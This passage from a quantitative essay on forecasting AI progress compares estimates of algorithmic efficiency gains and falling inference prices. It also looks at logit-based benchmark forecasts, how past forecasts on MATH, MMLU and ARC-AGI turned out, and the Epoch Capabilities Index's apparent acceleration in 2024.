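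"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Over nine years, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 190 at the slow end of that range and 17 million at the fast end. Pooling the ten best of some 90 versions of the formula gave a halving time of 7.8 months, with a wider range of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

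The paper's often-quoted total gain of 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023 is an extrapolation. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues warn that they saw no gain even half as large in their data.

The formula assumes that progress was exponential, so a good fit doesn't establish that it was. Later models also tended to use more compute, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the date from that of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) cites an argument by Whitfill that correcting for this correlation might reduce the estimated gain by about a factor of ten.

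Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with the correlation by estimating the effect of compute separately. They combined results on many benchmarks into one capability score, then compared models within three generations of Meta's Llama. The models in each generation share the same algorithms and data sources, so differences between them should mostly reflect compute. On average, the score rose by 0.168 for each unit of ln(compute). Among the leading models of all companies, it rose by 0.297 a year more than compute could explain:

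e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

The compute needed for a given score fell about sixfold a year. This estimate depends heavily on twelve Llama models. Using only the first generation gives a factor of 5 a year, using only the second gives 4, and using only Llama 3.1 gives 20. With statistical uncertainty included, the factor ranges from 1 to 50.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) measures capability differently, by the length of the tasks that models can complete, as estimated by the evaluation group METR. It estimates an efficiency gain of about 3.5-fold a year by calculating how much compute growth would explain the growth in task length, then subtracting the actual growth in compute. The estimate of compute's effect is again based on only two model families.

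| Estimate | Data | Yearly fall in compute needed (range) | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | ImageNet, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | 16 months |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | ImageNet | 2.5-fold (1.4–8) | 9 months |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold (1.8–6.3) | 8.4 months |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | METR's task lengths | 3.5-fold | 6.6 months |
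| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Many benchmarks combined | 6-fold (1–50) | 4.6 months |

Other definitions give even higher rates. *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a LessWrong post, estimates how quickly the compute needed to match a capability falls once some model has reached it. Its median estimate is 16-fold a year and its mean is 44- to 60-fold, though one commenter considers this an overestimate.

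### Whether progress sped up

The rise in the table's estimates from 1.7-fold to 6-fold a year isn't necessarily a structural break, because the estimates differ in method and field. The first two are for the same benchmark, but the halving time fell from 16 months to 9 when the method changed. Faster rates in other fields aren't new, since Hernandez and Brown had already found that the compute needed for machine translation halved every 4 to 6 months, although over only one to three years.

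The later estimates also include more kinds of progress. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues measured only pretraining, whereas benchmark scores and task lengths also reflect post-training. The estimate in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* includes post-training but is only slightly higher than theirs.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues tested directly for a break by letting the pace of progress differ before and after the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress looked faster after all five dates, but the difference was large only for 2017. Since they tried five dates, one large difference is weak evidence of a break. They conclude that the data don't strongly support a drastic speed-up, though their test could easily have missed a smaller one.

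The arrival of reasoning models is a more plausible break. Epoch AI's estimate that the new methods allowed a tenfold cut in pretraining describes a jump in level, which can raise a measured growth rate for years. If efficiency grew 2.7-fold a year and also jumped tenfold once in a three-year period, the average over the period would be

2.7 × 10^(1/3) ≈ 5.8

This is almost exactly the latest estimate. The numbers are very uncertain, so the match is partly a coincidence, but it shows that a sixfold yearly rate needn't mean the underlying pace has changed.

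#### Extending the 2020 rate to 2026

In May 2020, Hernandez and Brown reported that efficiency on ImageNet had doubled every 16 months. Extending that rate 79 months, to December 2026, gives 4.9 doublings, or a 31-fold gain. If efficiency instead grew sixfold a year over the same period, the gain would be about 130,000-fold, and the forecast would be too low by a factor of more than 4,000.

An analyst who instead used the translation rate from the same paper, a doubling every 6 months, would have forecast a 9,000-fold gain. The second Llama generation's rate of 4-fold a year would give the same gain, while the Llama 3.1 rate of 20-fold a year would give a 370-million-fold gain. The estimates of what happened therefore differ by more than the two forecasts do.

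Neither forecast can therefore be scored the way a bitcoin price forecast can. A proper test would find the least compute needed to match a 2020 model, such as GPT-3, using 2026 methods. Even that would measure progress only at that model's level of performance. Hernandez and Brown didn't offer their rate as a forecast, and thought it probably understated progress in the areas that attracted the most investment.

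### LSTMs, Transformers and scale

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the individual innovations behind the 22,000-fold gain. They trained a small language model with a modern design, replaced its components with older versions, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of 2. Multiplied together, the separate gains came to 21.7-fold, but making all the changes at once gave only a 7.9-fold improvement. Adding other studies' estimates for innovations the team hadn't tested, such as better training data, brought the total to about 76-fold, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

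They think most of the missing gain appears only at large scale and comes mainly from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes text one word at a time and keeps a running summary. A Transformer, a design introduced in 2017, can relate all the words in a passage to one another directly.

Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds of network at a range of small sizes. Any model has a minimum loss, because text is never fully predictable. The loss above this minimum fell in proportion to C^(−0.067) for LSTMs and C^(−0.093) for Transformers, where C is compute. To match a Transformer, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to

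C^(0.093/0.067) = C^1.39

The Transformer's efficiency advantage over the LSTM grows with compute (C) as C^0.39, or 2.4-fold for each tenfold increase in compute. The advantage was 7.9-fold at an easy target and 29-fold at a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated the curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, which they take as the compute budget of a notable model in 2023. At that scale, the estimated efficiency gain from switching from LSTMs to early Transformers was 352-fold.

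Another gain came from dividing compute differently between model size and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most extra compute into larger models, so that a developer with ten times the compute would train a model 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow about equally, by a factor of 3.2 for the same increase in compute. According to Gundlach and colleagues, this correction improved efficiency 3.7-fold at 2023 scale, if developers had been following the earlier advice.

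The remaining innovations contribute another factor of 2.6, which brings the total gain to about 3,360. On a log scale, the switch to Transformers accounts for 72% of the total, and the better division of compute for another 16%.

#### How firm the result is

These numbers depend on extrapolating to tens of thousands of times the compute of the largest experiments. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger, without changing the measured performance at 10¹⁶ operations, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The upper end would more than account for the 22,000-fold gain. They also acknowledge that few researchers have studied how to scale up LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap with Transformers.

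Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated a much smaller gain from the Transformer, of 7.2-fold (95% range 3.3 to 45.7), or about a fifth of all algorithmic progress on a log scale. The gain was almost the same at 10²² operations as at 10²⁵. But they used a formula in which Transformers reduce loss by the same percentage at every scale, so they could hardly have found an advantage that grows quickly with compute. Versions of the formula in which the exponents changed over time predicted the data about as well as the version they preferred.

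They had also warned that some innovations might help only large models. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments are better evidence on this point because they compare the two designs directly, but the 352-fold figure is a rough estimate.

### Efficiency without new inventions

If much of the gain depends on scale, efficiency can appear to improve every year without any new algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if developers kept using the same kind of Transformer but increased training compute 4.1-fold a year, efficiency measured against LSTMs would grow by about 63% a year, because the Transformer's advantage over LSTMs would grow with scale.

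In this calculation, Transformers with a mixture of experts, which save compute by using only part of the network for each word, have a constant twofold advantage over ordinary Transformers, so their relative efficiency doesn't grow. The same models therefore show either exponential progress or none, depending on which older design the analyst compares them with.

Many forecasts treat compute and efficiency as separate trends and multiply them. But if compute growth fell from 4.1-fold to 2-fold a year, the same relationship would reduce efficiency growth from 63% to about 27% a year. A forecaster who expected efficiency to keep growing by 63% would overestimate the combined effect by a factor of 3.5 after five years, even with a perfect forecast of compute.

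An innovation that saves the same share of compute at every scale causes a one-time jump in efficiency. An innovation whose advantage grows with scale can instead change the slope of the efficiency trend, but the new slope lasts only as long as compute keeps growing. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress is less smooth than an exponential, with long periods of small refinements between rare changes of architecture. But a rare change can still produce a smooth curve if developers take years to scale it up, which could explain why Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found no slowdown after the Transformer arrived.

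*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* accepts that the usual model, which multiplies algorithmic quality by training compute to get capability, is wrong for this reason. In its extreme alternative, better algorithms help only if developers have enough compute to use them. Even a sudden improvement in algorithms, such as one from automated AI research, would then have a limited effect until developers got more compute.

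Progress since 2023 suggests that efficiency doesn't depend on compute growth alone. After GPT-4, compute grew less than threefold for most leading models, which would have raised efficiency by only about 1.5-fold if the relationship above still held. Yet models improved greatly, and Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues cover innovations only up to 2023, which leaves out reasoning models and most recent work on reinforcement learning and data. Gains from these may also depend on scale, but the study's experiments can't show whether they do.

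### The price of a given score

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. It tracks the cheapest way to reach various scores on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents a question.

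Prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics but only 7- to 10-fold on games. The main data in *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) begin in 2023. Coarser evidence suggests that prices had been falling at a similar pace since late 2021.

This is faster than most estimates of efficiency growth, but the two series measure different things. Algorithmic efficiency, as estimated above, concerns the compute used to train a model. The price concerns the cost of running it:

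price per question = operations per question × cost per operation × markup

Cheaper chips and smaller profit margins lower the price of each answer without any change in algorithms. Developers can also train a small model for much longer than is an efficient use of training compute, because a small model costs less to run. Reaching a given score then takes more training compute, but each answer is cheaper.

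Training costs can also fall faster than algorithmic efficiency improves. Hernandez and Brown give the example of a contest to train an image model as cheaply as possible, in which the cost of reaching the target accuracy fell 184-fold in less than a year, from $2,323 to $12.60. The number of operations needed for the same accuracy had fallen only tenfold in about four years. Entrants also benefited from cheaper cloud computing and learned to use more of their chips' capacity.

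*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given benchmark score falls 5- to 10-fold a year, and attributes this to economic forces and better hardware as well as algorithms. It also cites a study by Cottier and colleagues that found falls of between 10- and 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's post, Nils Lehr points out that investors have subsidised AI companies, so prices may have fallen faster than costs.

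The 13-fold rate is also an average over scores that models reached at different times. Roodman and Bye find that the price of a newly reached score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new capability until competitors catch up. If the rate slows steadily on a log scale, the price falls about 350-fold over the two years. Extending the initial rate would predict a fall of more than 5,600-fold, so the forecast price would be 16 times too low. A forecaster who knows that prices usually fall more slowly with age can allow for this before a break shows up in the data.

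## Scores on single benchmarks

A benchmark score is usually the percentage of a fixed set of tasks that a model gets right, and charts of AI progress often track the best score so far. ARIMA suits such a series badly because it assumes that shocks can go in either direction and are about the same size at every level. The best score so far can only rise, and once it reaches 95%, it can rise by at most 5 points. It typically follows an S-shaped curve, staying near zero while the tasks are too hard, climbing steeply once models begin to solve them, and flattening near the ceiling.

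### The logit transform

Logarithms straighten exponential growth, and a similar transform, the logit, straightens an S-curve:

logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p))

The fraction p/(1 − p) is the odds, or the number of tasks solved for each task failed. Suppose a model solves 2% of tasks at first and its odds triple every year.

| Year | Score | Change in points | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | | −3.9 |
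| 1 | 5.8% | 3.8 | −2.8 |
| 2 | 15.5% | 9.7 | −1.7 |
| 3 | 35.5% | 20.0 | −0.6 |
| 4 | 62.3% | 26.8 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 83.2% | 20.9 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 93.7% | 10.5 | 2.7 |
| 7 | 97.8% | 4.1 | 3.8 |

The logit rises by 1.1 every year, so a random walk with drift forecasts it perfectly. On the raw scores the same model fails twice. In year 2 the average yearly change so far is 6.8 points, which gives a forecast of 36% for year 5, but the score that year is 83%. In year 4 the average of the last two changes is 23.4 points, which gives a forecast of 109% for year 6. An analyst of the raw scores might well see a structural break around year 3, although the odds tripled every year.

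The logit works less well near zero, and a score of 0% has no logit. On a benchmark with 100 tasks, going from one solved task to two could easily be luck, but it raises the logit by 0.7, as much as going from 50% to 67%. The real limits may also differ from 0% and 100%. Guessing gets 25% on questions with four options, and some benchmarks contain questions whose official answers are wrong. An analyst can rescale the scores to allow for this, but often learns where the ceiling is only when scores stop rising. If a series has been flat at zero, no transform can show when it will start to rise.

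### MATH and MMLU

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley researcher, commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks in the middle of each year from 2022 to 2025. Two tested language models. MATH contains competition mathematics problems, and MMLU multiple-choice exam questions from high school to professional level. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared the first year's forecasts with the results. The forecasters expected 12.7% on MATH, but the best model scored 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the best model scored about 68%. Both results were in the far tails of the forecast distributions. Progress was also slightly faster than expected on a video benchmark, but slower on a test of whether image classifiers can withstand deliberately altered pictures.

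These were the judgements of 60 to 70 people on the forecasting platform Hypermind, who could use whatever method they liked. They had little money at stake (an average of about $80 each per benchmark), and the platform limited how wide a distribution they could enter. But Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a well-regarded forecasting group, for a separate forecast without that limit. Samotsvety put 50.3% at around the 75th percentile for 2026, four years later.

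On MATH, a mechanical forecast would have done slightly worse than the human forecast. The record in August 2021 was 6.9%, and the benchmark was so new that only GPT-2 and GPT-3 had been tested on it. With no past growth in the record to extend, a trend forecast would have stayed at 6.9%, which was 43 points too low. The human forecast was 38 points too low. It implied that the odds of a correct answer would double in under a year, but they rose nearly 14-fold.

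That rise came from one model, Google's Minerva, whose result appeared on the day the forecasts resolved. Had they resolved a day earlier, when the record was about 7%, the naive forecast would have been almost exactly right and the human forecasters would have been too optimistic. When a series moves in jumps this large, one year's score is weak evidence of which method is better.

A forecaster who extended the trend after the jump would have made the opposite mistake. The logit had risen from −2.6 to 0.0, and another rise of 2.6 would have taken MATH to 93% by mid-2023. Repeating the rise in raw points gives 94%. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the record was 69.6%. Extending the trend would have given a forecast about 24 points too high, while the naive forecast was 19 points too low. Steinhardt had made a forecast by estimating the gains from likely improvements,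 such as larger models and more mathematical training text. The result fell near the middle of Steinhardt's distribution, at the 41st percentile.

Even the 69.6% figure depends on the contest's rules. A method from the same research project scored about 10 points higher, but it used training data that the rules didn't allow. Shortly afterwards another team reached 84.3% by letting GPT-4 write and run code, which broke the rule against calculators.

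MMLU was also less than a year old at the time of the first forecasts, too new for a reliable trend. GPT-3 had scored about 44% in 2020, and extending the growth in the logit from then to mid-2022 gives about 78% for mid-2023. GPT-4 scored 86%, so the trend was too low, but it was closer than the median of Hypermind's forecasters in July 2022, which was 72.5%.

Forecasters in a larger tournament in 2022 also underestimated progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters (generalists with excellent track records) gave probabilities of 9.3% and 7.2% to the eventual results on MATH and MMLU, while experts in the field gave 21.4% and 25%. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, a result to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance.

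Individual forecasters failed to beat either a no-change rule or a simple extrapolation of the current trend across the 38 questions resolved so far. The median forecast was much better than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat trend extrapolation either. This is only weak evidence about benchmarks, because the questions also covered subjects such as nuclear weapons and renewable energy. Many concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't happen, which favours simple rules.

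### ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles that the researcher François Chollet designed to test whether a system can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. Chollet, quoted by Willison (2024), says that scores rose from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize announced in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power.

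The table gives the forecasts an analyst could have made in mid-2024 from the two GPT scores. Because 0% has no logit, the last two rows assume that GPT-3's true success rate was slightly above zero.

| Method | Forecast for December 2024 | When the forecast reaches 75.7% |
|---|---|---|
| Naive forecast | 5% | never |
| Line through raw scores | 6% | around 2080 |
| Line through logits, GPT-3 at 0.5% | 7% | 2031 |
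| Line through logits, GPT-3 at 0.1% | 9% | 2028 |

All four forecasts for December were about 70 points too low. The logit brings the predicted date forward by half a century, but makes almost no difference to forecasts seven months ahead.

The size of this break depends on which systems the series includes. Chollet's figures are for general-purpose language models, but Maginative's *OpenAI's o3 Sets New Record, Scoring 87.5% on ARC-AGI Benchmark* reports that combinations of other systems had already scored above 81%. An analyst who followed the best score by any method would have seen a much smaller jump, or none. OpenAI had also trained o3 on the benchmark's public practice puzzles, and the version it released in April 2025 was not the one ARC Prize had tested.

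ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, has since introduced two harder versions. The first, ARC-AGI-2, uses the same kind of puzzle as the original. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives the top score in the 2025 competition, which ended in November, as 24%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the 2026 winner's score as 91.25%. Expressed as odds, the top score rose about 33-fold in thirteen months.

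A sudden rise in score can have several causes. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the competition's public leaderboard. It ran an open-weight language model on four modest graphics chips, without internet access. Frieder attributes the score to many complementary choices, including the way several agents wrote and tested candidate programs, the compression of the model to fit the hardware, and further training. On a benchmark where most tasks need several skills at once, small improvements in each skill can together produce a steep rise in the score.

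#### The same model with different software

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. A perfect score requires finishing every level in no more moves than a human baseline. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang et al., 2026) reports that the best verified score rose from 0.51% at launch to 7.78% in July, set by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A linear extrapolation of that rise to early September gives about 12% using raw scores and 27% using logits. ARC Prize reported on 3 September that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

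The same announcement gave GPT-6 Astra a second score of 99.9%. The difference came from the harness, the software that passes observations to a model and keeps a record of what it has done. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The other harness also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. The score on the standard harness also varied with reasoning effort, ranging from 38.6% at medium to 62.7% at the maximum.

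The low scores earlier in the year were partly due to the test conditions. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that retaining GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and condensing its history had tripled its score. Zeng and colleagues had the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% with the standard harness and 95.35% with theirs. Their procedure inflates the result somewhat, because they replayed low-scoring games at a higher effort setting and kept the better score. Still, most of the 82-point rise came without any change to the model.

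An analyst who combined these results in one series would find a very large structural break in July 2026, caused by a change in how the models were measured. Using only results from the standard harness avoids this problem but understates what the models could do.

Faisal reports that by December, nine months after the benchmark came out, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with the more generous harness. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years. Farmer and Lafond needed at least five yearly changes to estimate a trend in a technology's cost, and few benchmarks stay informative for that long.

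### Why averages are easier to forecast

In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?*, Owen (2024) extrapolated scores over training compute instead of time. Owen fitted curves to the results of smaller language models and used them to predict how models with ten times as much compute would score. For the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 difficult tasks, the forecasts were off by 6 percentage points on average. For single tasks from the wider BIG-Bench collection, they were off by 18 points. The single-task forecasts were still better than chance, but they are of little use for predicting whether the next model will be able to do a particular task.

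An average over many tasks is smoother than the score on one task because scores on different tasks rise sharply at different times. Suppose 20 tasks each jump from 0% to 100%, on dates spread evenly over ten years. Extending a single task's past scores would not predict its jump, but the average would rise by 10 points a year.

The gain from averaging depends on how far the errors on different tasks move together. If each of n tasks has a typical error s, and any two errors have correlation ρ, then

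squared error of the average = s²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

With s = 18, n = 23 and independent errors, the average would be off by about 3.8 points. Owen's 6 points correspond to a correlation of about 0.07 between errors, though the comparison is rough because the two figures come from different sets of tasks. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of tasks would reduce the error only to about 5 points.

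Averaging across benchmarks helps much less when a break affects most tasks at once, because the break makes scores more correlated. Reasoning models caused such a break by improving on mathematics, programming and puzzles together. The trend in an index of many benchmarks can therefore still change sharply, although the index should be less affected by the peculiarities of any one test.

Owen's errors also leave out part of the difficulty of forecasting by date. A forecaster then has to predict compute as well, and the relation between compute and scores shifts as algorithms improve. A curve fitted to ordinary language models could not have predicted o3's scores.

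### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Forecasters did much better in 2025. The website AI Digest asked 421 people, many of whom were early in AI careers and expected fast progress, to predict the best scores at the end of that year. The table shows four results from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, with starting scores that include o3. The last column shows how much the odds rose over the year.

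| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast | Result | Growth in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.7-fold |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 2.2-fold |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 8.2-fold |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 8.5-fold |

The median forecasts missed by 10 points on average, while the naive forecast missed by 30. Forecasters also came close on a fifth benchmark, RE-Bench, which compares AI models with human experts on machine-learning problems. They expected a score of 1.1, where 1 is the experts' level, and the actual score was 1.13.

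The forecasters benefited from a recent break. On FrontierMath, o3 had just raised the record from 2% to 24%, and AI Digest added o3's scores several weeks after the survey opened. Someone forecasting the same benchmark a few months earlier would have started from 2%, with no sign that a jump was coming. The good result in 2025 is therefore evidence that people can forecast a year ahead when progress continues at a pace they have already seen, but weaker evidence that they can foresee a change in that pace.

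Growth in the odds differed fivefold between the four benchmarks. Even a forecaster who had known the average growth, about fourfold, and applied it to each benchmark would have missed the individual scores by 14 points on average, though they would have predicted the average of the four scores to within about a point. Choosing the growth rate with hindsight almost guarantees a small error on the average score, but it can't remove the errors on single benchmarks.

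Some of the misses had specific causes. On Cybench, several people who explained their forecasts argued from how hard the benchmark seemed instead of extending its trend. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that might suggest their models were dangerous. On SWE-bench Verified, some expected scores to climb quickly to a ceiling near 90%. That ceiling was plausible, since Epoch AI estimates that 5–10% of the benchmark's tasks are flawed and found that 87% had been solved by at least one model, but no single model reached it in time. A few forecasts for RE-Bench exceeded the theoretical maximum score, an error that a bounded transform would have prevented.

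A later panel was again too cautious. In late 2025, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed experts about the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. Their median forecasts were scores of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

The forecast for 2030 came true about five years early, but one reader pointed out that the section had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best models before it had solved one each, covering three different problems in total. With so few problems, a score of 33% has a standard error of about 12 points, so another set of equally hard problems might easily have given 20% or 45%. The survey question counts the best score on any set, so a lucky high score still counts even if later scores are lower.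 Forecasters who predict the score of a typical leading model, and forget that the question takes the best score from many models, will tend to be too low even if they judge the pace of progress correctly.

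## The Epoch Capabilities Index and the speed-up of 2024

Averaging scores over many tasks makes them easier to forecast, but a simple average works only if every model is run on the same benchmarks. Developers stop reporting old benchmarks once their models score near the maximum, and few people run new benchmarks on old models. Epoch AI therefore introduced the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in October 2025. It combines results from dozens of benchmarks into a single score for each model, so the series can continue after any one benchmark saturates.

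### One scale for models and benchmarks

The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, in which Ho and colleagues give each model m a capability C_m and each benchmark b a difficulty D_b on the same scale. They assume that

score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The logistic function σ reverses the logit, so this is the same as

logit(score) = α_b(C_m − D_b)

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope α_b determines how quickly scores rise with capability. It is steeper when the benchmark's tasks are more similar in difficulty.

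Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. They found the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that most closely reproduced those scores. This method can compare two models that share no benchmarks if a third model shares benchmarks with each of them.

The benchmark scores don't determine the scale's zero or unit. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI chose to set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between them. On Ho and colleagues' original scale, the models scored 1.81 and 2.65, so one point equals 0.042 original units.

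How much one index point changes a test score depends on the benchmark's slope. Here are the predicted scores on two invented benchmarks, both with a difficulty of 140.

| Model's ECI | Score if the slope is 1 | Score if the slope is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 40% | 11% |
| 135 | 45% | 26% |
| 140 | 50% | 50% |
| 145 | 55% | 74% |
| 150 | 60% | 89% |

Because the zero is arbitrary, a model at 150 is not "15% more capable" than one at 130.

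A single number describes the models fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 25 results, the formula explains 71% of the variation in scores on average. But Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests programming, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. The index therefore depends partly on which skills the available benchmarks test.

### A bend in April 2024

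In December 2025 Epoch AI looked for a change in the index's pace of growth. It scored 149 models released over the previous four years and kept the 17 that had set a new record. It then fitted two connected straight lines to those scores, tried 5,000 dates for the point where they met, and chose the date that gave the smallest squared errors.

| | Best estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Points per year before the bend | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
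| Points per year after the bend | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Ratio of the two | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the bend | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

The bend lowered the BIC by 3.4, from 50.4 to 47.0. That is moderate evidence for a bend, much weaker than the evidence for the slowdown in frontier training compute, where a bend lowered the BIC by 21. When Epoch AI repeatedly drew new samples from the 17 records, the bent line had the lower BIC in about 80% of the samples.

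The evidence is weakest for the early years. Epoch AI accepted pre-2023 models with as few as three benchmark scores, and warns that some of the estimates for these models are very uncertain. GPT-3.5, for example, scored 118.6, with a range of 104 to 122. Only six of the 17 records came before the bend, and four of those date from the winter of 2021–22. Epoch AI reports that excluding the pre-2023 models makes little difference to its conclusions.

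The early records also rose unevenly. Between Google's GLaM in December 2021 and GPT-4 in March 2023, the record rose from 109 to 126, or about 13 points a year. It then gained only 1.5 points in the next thirteen months. The pace of 8.3 points a year averages a fast stretch and a nearly flat one, so if the early scores are right, the pace since 2024 is less new than it looks from the two lines.

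#### The date and the reasoning models

Epoch AI links the speed-up to reasoning models. The first of these, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, came out on 12 September 2024, five months after the estimated bend and after the end of its 90% range. This gap may not count against the link, because the method could easily have dated the bend too early. It fits two lines that have to meet, so if capability jumped in September and also began to grow faster, the lines would meet before the jump.

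Later data suggest that this happened. In September 2026 Epoch AI fitted separate lines to record-setting reasoning models and to the best of the other models, without requiring the lines to meet. On 12 September 2024 the line for reasoning models was 4.7 points above the other line. The two would cross in early February 2024 if the line for reasoning models were extended backwards. A bend dated to April is therefore compatible with a break in September.

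### Eight curves and four measures

A curve with a bend in it may fit past data and still be useless for forecasting. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore compares eight curves by how well each predicted data that was not used to fit it.

| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant |
| Separate lines for reasoning models and others | a + bt for each group | Constant within each group |
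| Line with an optional bend | One or two connected lines, chosen by BIC | Constant after the bend |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | Rises, at a rate that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at time t₀ |

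Epoch AI fitted these curves to four measures of capability. The first was the index itself, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022. The second was the logarithm of METR's time horizon, which tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete. Epoch AI built the other two from results on individual questions, one from several mathematics benchmarks combined and the other from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code.

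The analysts compared the curves in a walk-forward test, which for the index started in June 2024. They calculated the RMSE at several forecast horizons, but had decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by the error at six months.

Fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the smallest errors on three of the four measures. Reasoning models started from a higher level, and their scores then improved two to three times as fast. This held whether the analysts used only record-setting models or all the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It also held when they filled in daily values between records, which prevents a run of frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

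The winning curve benefited somewhat from hindsight. There were no reasoning models in June 2024, and nobody could have fitted a separate line to them until several had come out. The test shows that two lines describe the change better than one, but not that a forecaster would have known where to divide the data. The power law for bitcoin similarly benefited from hindsight.

Epoch AI also cautions that "reasoning" is a loose label for several changes that happened within a few months. Developers began using more inference compute and more reinforcement learning in post-training, and their models began writing out intermediate steps. The data can't separate the effects of these changes.

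#### The measure without a break

A single straight line did best on WeirdML. Epoch AI suggests that this is because developers haven't concentrated on training models for the benchmark's unusual conditions, in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. But the WeirdML data cover only about a year before the first reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a break.

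The three measures that showed a speed-up mostly cover mathematics and programming. These fields suit reinforcement learning because software can check answers automatically. Progress may have sped up less on tasks with no clear right answer. If so, a forecaster who applied the index's new pace to all kinds of work would overestimate progress.

#### Why several curves stayed close

Several of the accelerating curves did almost as well as the separate lines. To test this ranking, Epoch AI repeated it many times, each time leaving out one observation or a block of days. It counted a curve among the best if the curve beat the top-ranked model in at least 5% of these trials. Several curves did, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise growth rate.

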